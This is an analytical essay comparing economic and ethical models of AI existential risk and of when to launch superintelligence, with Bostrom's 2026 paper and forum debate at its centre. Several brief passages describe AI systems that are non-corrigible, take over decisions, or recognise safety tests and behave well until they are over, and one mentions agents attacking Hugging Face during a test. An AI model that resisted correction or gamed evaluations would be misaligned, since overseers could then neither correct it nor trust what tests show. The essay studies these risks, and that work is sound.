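The result is a problem for anyone who uses the argument from comparison to play down the danger. With a coefficient of 2, a planner facing a 1 percent risk would build AI, since the cutoff for fast growth is 4.9 percent, but would usually pay a great deal to make it safer. A company has less reason to pay because it bears only a small part of the harm. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, makes this point more generally in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), examining why markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction.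 Jones suggests that governments could tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that growth would explode only if such an AI took over the main decisions, because waiting for humans to decide would slow everything down. The planner in their model chooses between an AI takeover, with growth of perhaps 30 percent a year, and a world that keeps growing at 1.75 percent a year with no risk from AI.

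After a takeover, doom can come about in two ways. The AI may have the wrong goals from the start, or it may start with good goals but be "non-corrigible", meaning that it doesn't correct them when people learn that they were mistaken or when circumstances change. If there is an even chance that the AI arrives, that it then takes over, that its goals are wrong, and that it is non-corrigible if its goals are good, p(doom) is about 19 percent.

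Growiec and Prettner calculate both the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept and, separately, how long humanity would have to survive for the planner to accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone in the end. With 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent, they find:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
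|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(The paper's text gives the second risk as 0.0028 percent, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.) With a coefficient of 2, a 3 in 100,000 chance of immediate extinction is enough to make the planner refuse AI under every combination of growth and discount rates in the paper.

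When Growiec and Prettner let the risk rise along with consumption, a planner with a coefficient of 1.5 or 2 almost always refuses AI too. If the risk levels off, the same planner accepts AI only when the yearly risk stays extremely small. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or chief executives will probably make the real decision, and they suspect that such people are unusually willing to accept existential risk.

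With the same coefficient, Jones would accept a several percent risk of extinction, while Growiec and Prettner would accept 0.001 percent. They differ almost entirely because they assume different values for a year of life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum that makes life worth living. They may have measured consumption in dollars and set that minimum at one dollar a year. With a coefficient of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value, their planner would have accepted a risk of about 8 percent.

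Jones's choice also has a problem, because with a coefficient of 2, a value of six implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and most of them would surely disagree. This simple formula can't match both what Americans pay for safety and the fact that poor people value their lives, so the exact cutoffs aren't very reliable. Giving poor people's lives a positive value in the formula would lower Jones's cutoffs further, which supports his view that rich people should risk very little for more consumption.

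Growiec and Prettner count future people in their model through the discounted average welfare at each later date. They write that a more patient planner would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their results show this only when the coefficient is 1 or lower. At 1.5 and 2, which they consider more realistic, the most patient planner accepts the lowest risk.

### Whether standing still is safe

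In the models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner, planners can refuse AI and face no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that stagnation is not perfectly safe if any dangerous technology already exists. Aschenbrenner, who also argued that no government would keep an AI treaty, had earlier made the point more strongly in *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He now runs an investment firm that bets on AI, though the argument began as a student paper.

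The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* starts with state risk alone, where the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity can survive in the long run only if this chance eventually falls towards zero, because catastrophe becomes certain over enough time if the yearly chance stays above any fixed positive level. If humanity is passing through a dangerous period on the way to a safe one, faster technological progress shortens the time in danger.

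Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years and carries a state risk of 0.2 percent a year. The total risk is 1 − *e*^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. If faster progress halves the period to 50 years, the total falls to about 9.5 percent. If technology stops advancing halfway through, the risk continues at 0.2 percent a year, and the total reaches 63 percent after 500 years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask readers to imagine a disaster that sends the world back to the technology of 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. They attribute nearly all of the danger to technology, citing an estimate that natural events have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in a given year.

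The argument depends heavily on how much unborn people count. Someone with 40 years left to live faces a risk of about 8 percent whether the dangerous period lasts 50 years or 100. Shortening the period from 100 years to 50 benefits only people alive after the first 50 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure success by whether a catastrophe ever happens, which suits a person who cares about the very long run. If catastrophe is certain eventually, faster progress can't make matters worse by this measure, but it could be much worse for people now alive because it might bring the catastrophe into their lifetimes.

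The simple model also gives no reason to expect that future technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one by adding a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Rich societies can afford more safety, so the yearly risk may first rise and then fall, along what economists call a Kuznets curve. (Simon Kuznets proposed that inequality follows such a path as countries develop.)

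In their example, *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of its potential output that society consumes. The yearly risk is proportional to *A*^*α* *x*^*β*, with *β* larger than *α*. If *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, doubling *A* while keeping *x* the same doubles the risk. If society halves *x* when *A* doubles, it consumes as much as before and the risk falls by half. As technology improves, society can therefore always lower the risk without consuming less than before.

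This result depends on the assumption that *β* is larger than *α*. If *α* were larger, each advance would make the world more dangerous even if people gave up everything they could have gained from it. Whether the assumption holds for AI is the main thing in dispute. The result also requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly, so that rich people would rather pay for safety than for more goods. This same preference makes Jones's planner refuse a risky AI, and it makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner willing to pay for safety once growth has made everyone rich.

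State risk can change Jones's result considerably. Suppose a world without AI faces a state risk of 0.2 percent a year indefinitely, and AI would remove it. With a coefficient of 2 and 10 percent growth, his cutoff rises from 4.9 to about 14 percent. If the state risk continues with AI, the cutoff hardly changes. Anyone who cites the dangers of going without AI therefore needs to explain how AI would end them.

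### When faster growth adds to the risk

In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a growth rate that minimises total risk, which they say is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety, but above it people have to choose between the two. This claim is more careful than the one in Aschenbrenner's essay, and it leaves open whether the AI industry is above or below that rate.

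Speed matters less for transition risk. If each new experiment has a fixed chance of destroying the world, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total chance unchanged. Stopping before the most dangerous ones would reduce it. If hurried experiments are more dangerous than slow ones, acceleration raises the total chance. In the 100-year example, suppose building superintelligence adds a transition risk of 10 percent at the slower pace. Halving the dangerous period lowers the total risk only if the transition risk at the faster pace is below about 19 percent.

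Competition can push an AI company to release its next model before anyone understands the last one, which may make each step in AI development more dangerous.

The result for state risk also requires all technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology advances faster while protective policies and tools improve at their old pace. The total risk then becomes unlimited, and the chance of long-term survival, which was positive at the slower speed, falls to zero.

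Accelerating AI alone could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If dangerous AI arrives ten years earlier but the defences against it arrive on their original date, people are exposed to it for ten more years. At a risk of 0.5 percent a year, this adds about 5 percentage points to the total risk. AI might also speed up the defences, but a company that makes its models more capable doesn't automatically make governments or safety researchers faster.

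The newsletter article *AI acceleration* discusses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work and calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk" in its title. Their paper supports that claim much more weakly than it supports faster technological progress in general. Even the case for general progress can fail if governments manage the risks badly enough, because the paper assumes a planner who can spend on safety whenever the benefit justifies it. The American government's refusal to slow AI in 2026 gives little reason to assume that a real government would behave like that planner.

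### Slowing down to learn

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both state risk and transition risk in a model of a single AI laboratory. If the lab develops its AI models more slowly, state risk accumulates for longer and transition risk stays the same. Slowing down therefore helps only if the lab uses the extra time for safety research, which makes every later model less dangerous.

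Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period would last 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. He asks whether a regulator could cap the monthly risk at about 1 percent without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

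To stay below the cap, the lab would have to make its final model about 57 times less dangerous. If it put all its computing power into safety research, this would take at least 17 months. In Gan's solution, the lab spends the permitted delay on safety research and then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, development then takes an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and the lab can use the rest for more safety research.

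In his scenario, this reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would get nothing for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services over five years. If safety research is as productive as the forecasts suggest, another version of the plan would reduce the loss to about 4 percent.

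The conclusion depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan notes that nobody has measured this. If safety research is too unproductive, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. Gan also treats the rival's speed as fixed.

Gan reports the risk and the cost to customers separately and doesn't weigh one against the other, so his model requires no assumption about whether unborn people count. It also can't be used to judge whether 8 percent is low enough. If that 8 percent were a risk of extinction, Jones's planner with a coefficient of 2 would accept it in exchange for a doubled lifespan but not for faster growth.

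## Life expectancy and the timing of superintelligence

In Jones's models, longer lives justify a far higher risk of extinction than extra wealth does. Bostrom bases the argument of his 2026 working paper almost entirely on longer lives. He asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence if they care only about how long and how well they will live.

Bostrom compares the choice to build superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months left. Bypass surgery could kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. He also has to decide when to have it, since waiting might get him a more skilful surgeon but his heart may fail first. Bostrom prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, while people who decline to build superintelligence still die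 of disease and old age.

The comparison makes the decision look more urgent than it is, because the average person has about 40 years left, not a few months. A patient with 40 years left could wait a long time for a better surgeon. The paper's calculations do use the 40 years, and they often favour waiting. The copy on Bostrom's website says it becomes "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the copy on the forum LessWrong says only that this becomes "plausible".

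### The choice between now and never

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. The 1,400 years he expects after a successful launch are based on an annual death risk of about 0.07 percent (1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400).

If launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability *x*, it gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than the 40 years they would have without it whenever *x* is below a cutoff of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left after a successful launch, and the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the cutoff would be about 67 percent.

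Readers can easily mistake the 97 percent for advice, partly because Bostrom headed his tables "Acceptable AI-risk". He told one reader on the forum that he did not mean the calculation to show that such a risk is "acceptable", and that saying so could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that launching raises life expectancy. At a risk of 96 percent, for example, the average rises from 40 to 56 years, but people would most likely die immediately.

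### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025, or 1 in 40), *m*₁ the yearly death rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. If *r* is 0.1, the risk falls by a little under a tenth each year.

If the risk is now *p*, waiting one more year has three effects on the average person's expected years of life:

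- they may die before the launch, which costs *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years
- the launch becomes safer, which adds *r* × *p* × 1,400 years
- they live through the year of waiting, which adds about one year

Waiting is worthwhile until the cost equals the two gains. Since 1 ÷ 1,400 is *m*₁, dividing everything by 1,400 gives *m*₀(1 − *p*) = *rp* + *m*₁. The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to:

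- *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and *r* is 0.1. Another year of research then adds about 70 years of expected life and takes away only 17.5, so people should wait. The gain and the loss are equal, at about 28 years, when the risk falls to 19.4 percent. That takes about 9.5 years, during which 21 percent of the population dies of ordinary causes, but the average person's expected years of life still rise from 700 to about 900.

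With a starting risk of 50 percent and *r* at 1, the risk falls by 63 percent a year, and the best time to launch is after about three years, when the risk reaches 2.4 percent. If *r* is 0.01, launching is best at any risk below 69 percent, so with the same starting risk people should not wait.

Fast and slow safety progress therefore both favour an early launch. Fast research removes most of the danger within a few years, leaving little reason to wait longer, while slow research removes so little each year that the deaths during the wait outweigh that benefit. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the longest wait the formula gives is about 9.6 years, when *r* is about 0.08. If *r* is below about 0.024, it gives no wait at all.

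The wait can be much longer when the starting risk is very high. One of Bostrom's tables gives a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year. A reader on the forum found that the figure should be about 31.4 years, and the formula confirms this.

The formula takes the speed of safety research, *r*, as given. Even if *r* was zero because developers had neglected safety, the formula's best policy would be to launch immediately at any risk below 97 percent. If developers could raise *r* by spending more on safety, that would be their best option, but the formula only compares launching with waiting.

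### Discounting and the value of extra years

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways. The table shows the best waiting time when the risk starts at 50 percent, for different annual rates at which safety research reduces the remaining risk. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
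| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting future years of life matters a great deal if safety research is slow, but hardly at all if it is fast. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 1.8 times as much as 40 years, because most of the extra years are so far away. If safety never improves, discounting at this rate lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 97 to 44 percent. If safety improves by 0.1 percent a year and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait at this ordinary discount rate is 142 years, although Bostrom writes that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is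 quite high.

The better life would be after the launch, the more people lose by waiting. A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want it sooner. However, no improvement in life is large enough to justify launching immediately in every case. If the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, even an infinitely good future would be worth waiting about 3.6 years for, because launching too early could destroy any chance of reaching it.

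The last row of the table takes into account that most people would rather add ten years to a short life than to a very long one. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He represents this caution with a coefficient of 0.26, taken from health economics. Someone with that coefficient would refuse the coin flip, but would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double the value of the life ahead of them. Many people would surely refuse that too. He concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results, but he tested only fairly mild risk aversion.

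With all these changes, and research that removes 10 percent of the risk each year, launching at the best time still carries a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

### A short pause once AGI exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so Bostrom separates the time until AGI is ready to launch from any pause after that. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months. Over the next five years, at the 5 percent rate, it falls by less than a quarter of what is left.

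Suppose AGI is five years away and research removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 percent, 16 months if it starts at 50 percent, and a little over two years if it starts at 80 percent. Pauses of 3.6 months and 16 months recur across the scenarios because Bostrom assumes that research slows down at those points. His finding that a brief pause is best therefore depends heavily on his guess about how long rapid progress would last.

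When Bostrom lets people bring AGI forward as well, he finds that they should often do so and then pause. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The two halves of the advice are not equally likely to happen. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, his assumptions give the average person these expected years of life, without discounting:

| | 16-month pause | No pause |
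|---|---|---|
| AGI now | 1,002 | 700 |
| AGI in five years | 960 | 762 |

Hurrying adds about 40 years if the pause happens and loses about 60 if it doesn't. Hurrying is therefore worthwhile only if the pause is more than about 60 percent likely, and hurrying without pausing is the worst of the four options. A company has commercial reasons to hurry, but it would have to pause when its product was most valuable and its rivals were close behind. Bostrom himself says any company's lead is currently only a small number of months. The companies that halted some work in the summer of 2026 mostly did so for a few weeks.

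The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous life is in the meantime. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or could set off a war, which would favor a shorter pause. An effective treatment for ageing would favor a longer one. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years. Fewer people would then die during the wait than die in ten years at present.

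### Testing before launch

Fixing a launch date in advance is a poor plan if researchers can find out how dangerous the system is. Bostrom therefore considers a system whose initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test it each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its current risk. In this model, the best policy is to launch soon after a series of passes and to keep working after failures.

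In a scenario where AGI is five years away and research removes 10 percent of the risk each year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In a scenario where AGI is already available, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly, because people no longer keep waiting after good results.

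These are weak tests, since a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Worse, a dangerous system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Haggstrom, in his criticism of Amodei, points to growing evidence that today's models are beginning to develop the situational awareness this would require. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, a series of passes could persuade people to launch when they should have waited. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

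### Old, sick and poor people

The best launch date for the average person can be a bad one for many individuals. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk starts at 50 percent and *r* is 0.1, someone with five years left to live should prefer an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from a successful launch. Bostrom concludes that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier date.

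Bostrom rejects the opposing view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from living longer. On this view, the old would benefit less from a launch and the young would risk their chance of reaching 70, so the best date would be later. He replies that old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

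He is right that old people usually want to keep living, but his argument about priority counts only how badly off people would be without superintelligence. A child who died in a failed launch would have had a much shorter life than a pensioner who died waiting for a safer launch. Someone who gives priority to people with the shortest lives could therefore favour a later launch, even if they don't accept that 70 years of life is enough.

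### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that even if a perfect pause would help, a real one could do harm, and he lists 14 ways this might happen. Several concern what happens to AI development itself:

- Work could move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, or continue in secret.
- An exemption for national security could shift work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup.
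- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ends.
- The world would remain exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced.

Other risks are political. People who saw no benefit from an early pause might refuse a later, more necessary one, and those who warned of dangers that did not appear could lose credibility. Campaigning for a pause could radicalise some supporters and lead companies to sideline their safety researchers. It could also convince governments that AI is a strategic prize, so that they race harder. Governments might write rules that produce paperwork instead of safety, accuse each other of cheating, or build an enforcement system that they later use to oppress people. A pause could also cause a recession and make people fight over limited resources, which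 is close to Thiel's fear about stagnation.

Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. It could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent over time, because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom's own model avoids this problem if safety research is making progress, because its formula gives a level of risk at which to launch, and each year of research brings the risk closer to that level. One forum reader thought the model did have the problem, since each new generation using it would wait as long as the last.

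He doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Another forum reader objected that many items describe pauses that fail to stop development. That is a reason to design a stricter pause, but stricter enforcement would make oppression more likely. Bostrom accepts that calls for a pause could do some good even if they fail, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

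He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it requires no new bureaucracy and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban might remove that exemption, but he thinks it is more likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere. He also sees room for a more limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

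### Whether people want what the model counts

Haggstrom was dismayed that Bostrom, a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, had written a paper that mostly favours rushing ahead. He objects that it counts only people now alive, and mostly only their well-being. He acknowledges that Bostrom states these limits openly, but suspects that they allow Bostrom to disown a recommendation that readers will take from the paper anyway.

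Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He suggests asking an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept to live to 1,000. He expects that they would be baffled by the question rather than accept even a 1 percent chance. He has no survey to support this, but people do care about things other than their own lifespan, and saying they are confused about their true preferences would be a kind of paternalism. He also complains that the paper never mentions consent.

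Bostrom answered similar criticisms on the forum. He said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, and that complicated ethical questions are easier to study one part at a time. He agreed that people's concern for their children favours waiting, but added that their concern for their parents favours hurrying. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis, which he had "lamely" put off.

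One critic, whom later commenters identify as the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, predicted that people would cite the paper in support of acceleration and ignore its limits. Bostrom called this plausible. His disclaimers make clear that he isn't recommending an early launch, but his results still aren't useful to anyone who cares about considerations the paper leaves out.

A forum reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19 to about 6 percent, and the people who wait can still expect about 1,000 years of life. Waiting somewhat longer than the selfish optimum lowers life expectancy only slightly, because the gain in safety nearly makes up for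 the deaths during the wait. Even slightly unselfish people should therefore reject the paper's early dates.

Another critic said that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on remote chances of immortality. This is only partly right. A 1 percent chance of living for 1,400 years is worth 14 years, so under the model, earlier generations should have refused. At 5 percent they should have accepted, and if several generations had done so, humanity would almost certainly be extinct.

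### Trading most lives for a few long ones

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p(doom) could more generally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A forum reader pointed out that the simple model would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have now. Most people would consider such a launch monstrous.

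The reader then argued that a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is even worse than the certainty of killing 97 percent of people, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. On this view, anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer the second option, monstrous as it is, to the gamble in the model.

In this exchange, Bostrom said he did not mean that a 97 percent risk was acceptable. He added that his later models take more into account, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. Some people also object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance beforehand. The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. At the 19.4 percent risk in the earlier example, the equivalent is killing about 1.6 billion people so that everyone else can live much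 longer.

The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is a better defense for a government that fails to stop a launch than for the company that launches. The company would be taking the action that kills people, even if it hoped nobody would die.

### Doubts about the promised lifespan

Some readers doubted that success would give everyone 1,400 years. One suggested that only about 3,000 billionaires might get the treatment. The world's average life expectancy would then rise by only a few hours, and the cutoff for launching now would be about 0.001 percent. But because the cutoff depends on the average, it can be high even when most people would take the risk without gaining any years. If a tenth of the population lived for 1,400 years and everyone else for 40, the average would be 176 years and the cutoff 77 percent.

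If everyone benefits, the exact lifespan matters much less once waiting is an option. One reader argued that assuming a lifespan of a billion years instead of 1,400 would make the model favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom admitted that he chose 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily but denied that his fuller models behave this way. Even in the basic model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and *r* at 0.1, an unlimited lifespan shortens the wait only from 9.5 to 9.2 years. A lifespan of 60 years lengthens it to about 20. Doubts about longevity therefore change the timing a lot only if the gain in lifespan is small.

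Several readers thought people might live much longer without superintelligence, through anti-ageing research or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone uses them and that progress against ageing has been slow. One critic complained that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because by his own account such a breakthrough could justify waiting 50 years.

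Another reader worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. The model counts a failed launch as immediate death, so it leaves this danger out. Including it would lower the cutoff, though other readers doubted that people with unlimited wealth would have much reason to mistreat the rest.

### Supporters of the paper

One commenter praised Bostrom for pointing out that a pause could deprive billions of living people of cures that AI might bring. The commenter argued that most people care mainly about themselves and their families, citing low birth rates and experiments by Schubert and colleagues on how bad people think extinction is. Those experiments support the claim only weakly, since participants reminded of the long-term future were about twice as likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. The commenter also said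 their case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, so it shares Bostrom's focus on living people without relying on his high cutoffs.

Another supporter sees AI as the most promising way out of an age of nuclear weapons and other existential dangers. That is a claim about state risk and has little to do with longevity. A third commenter disagreed with the paper's conclusions but defended the exercise, arguing that philosophers often work out what a view implies without holding it.

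### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Bostrom's formula requires a value for *r*. In the 50 percent example, the best wait is 9.5 years if *r* is 0.1 and zero if *r* is 0.01, and nobody knows which value is closer to the truth. In his November 2026 model, Gan treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and asks how high it would have to be for a regulator to guarantee limits on both the monthly risk and the delay.

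If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest, the laboratory in his scenario needs at least 17 months of it to stay under the risk limit, and the deadline allows 30. If the true productivity is less than 57 percent of the forecast, no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline. Doing safety research first and then developing AI at the usual speed meets both only if productivity is at least about 70 percent of the forecast.

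Under this policy, an 8 percent risk remains and customers lose 13 percent of five-year service value. Both figures assume that safety research is less productive than forecast. The 75 percent risk at full speed assumes that it is as productive as forecast, so the comparison probably understates how much the policy helps.

Gan also gives a reason to be careful with the advice to hurry first and pause later. Bostrom puts all the danger from AI at the moment of launch, so in his model nothing can go wrong while developers rush towards AGI. In Gan's model, both training and operating a stronger system are dangerous. Safety research may be more productive once a laboratory's models are more capable, but a catastrophe could happen before the pause. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, without any launch.

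As Gan says, the scenario's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. One is the 75 percent risk of a permanent loss of human control, which people might survive. If that loss did mean death for everyone, then by Bostrom's method the average person would have 350 expected years of life with a launch at full speed, and about 1,260 with a one-year delay to learn first. A reduction in risk of less than one percentage point would be enough to make a year's delay worthwhile if the starting risk were 75 percent, but if it were 5 percent, the delay would have to cut the risk almost in half.

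## Ethical arguments about future people, replacement and consent

Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence counts only people now alive, and it often favours launching within a few years. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of failing

The 2003 paper starts by estimating how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. The supercluster contains roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, each century of delay would mean a hundred billion trillion fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for every second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about a quadrillion times as large.

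These figures seem to demand the fastest possible progress, until one includes the chance of never settling the stars at all. Suppose humanity could use the supercluster for a billion years. Arriving ten million years late would waste 1 percent of that time, and raising the chance of arriving by one percentage point would gain about as much. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. (Writers now mostly use his phrase for the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, though he meant the cost of delay.)

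By the same arithmetic, people should delay superintelligence by a century if doing so lowers existential risk by as little as one in ten million. But the delay has to lower the total risk, including the risk of a catastrophe during the wait. In the earlier example, with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, that risk is almost 10 percent over a century. On the impersonal view, people deciding how long to wait should worry about this risk and hardly at all about the lost time.

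Bostrom also considered what follows if only existing people matter. They might live to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, but only if it arrives before they die of old age, so speed becomes important too, as it does in his 2026 model.

### Permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four kinds. Humanity could die out, stagnate permanently without ever reaching technological maturity, reach maturity in a badly and irreversibly flawed way, or reach it in good condition and later ruin its prospects. By technological maturity, he means something close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature.

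Permanent stagnation includes a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, but also one that stops advancing while its people live comfortably for a million years. Thiel fears stagnation over a much shorter period. Evidence that incomes would keep rising for decades without AI has little bearing on Bostrom's fear of permanent stagnation.

The impersonal view therefore supports a long delay that lowers the risk but opposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, at least if humanity needs superintelligence to reach technological maturity. But a government can't guarantee a permanent ban, because later generations could repeal it. Someone who holds the impersonal view therefore has to ask how likely the ban is to last forever.

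Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe. A ban would give researchers time to reduce this to 5 percent but has a 10 percent chance of never ending. If a permanent ban also counts as an existential catastrophe, the total risk with the ban is 14.5 percent, so the ban is better. It would be worse only if the chance of its never ending were above about 16 percent.

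Many people wouldn't see comfortable stagnation as a catastrophe. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named* proposes separating stagnation from extinction. It says most ethical views would prioritize preventing extinction, and treats whether to prioritize preventing stagnation as a separate question. The case against a permanent ban therefore depends on more controversial values than the case against a reckless launch.

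### Doubts about counting future people

The simplest objection to the impersonal view is that a person who dies in an AI catastrophe loses the rest of their life, but people who might have been born around distant stars lose nothing if they never exist.

The person-affecting view has its own problem, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. If governments delayed superintelligence by fifty years, hardly anyone born two centuries from now would have existed without the delay. The person-affecting view then gives us no reason to leave those people a good world instead of a miserable one, which most people find hard to accept.

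The impersonal view has equally unwelcome results. By Bostrom's most cautious figure, settling the supercluster one second sooner would create over a thousand times as many lives as there are people today. If only the total matters, a policy that killed almost everyone now alive would be justified as long as the survivors settled the supercluster a second earlier. Most people who care about the far future would not support that policy, so they must also accept some limit on what anyone may do to the living.

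The calculations also multiply very small probabilities by enormous numbers. Bostrom's 2013 paper estimates that at least ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth, so cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, has some sympathy for this reasoning but distrusts its conclusions. With Bostrom's largest estimates, even a one in a million trillion trillion chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks his chance of setting off a global catastrophe is higher than that whenever he crosses a street.

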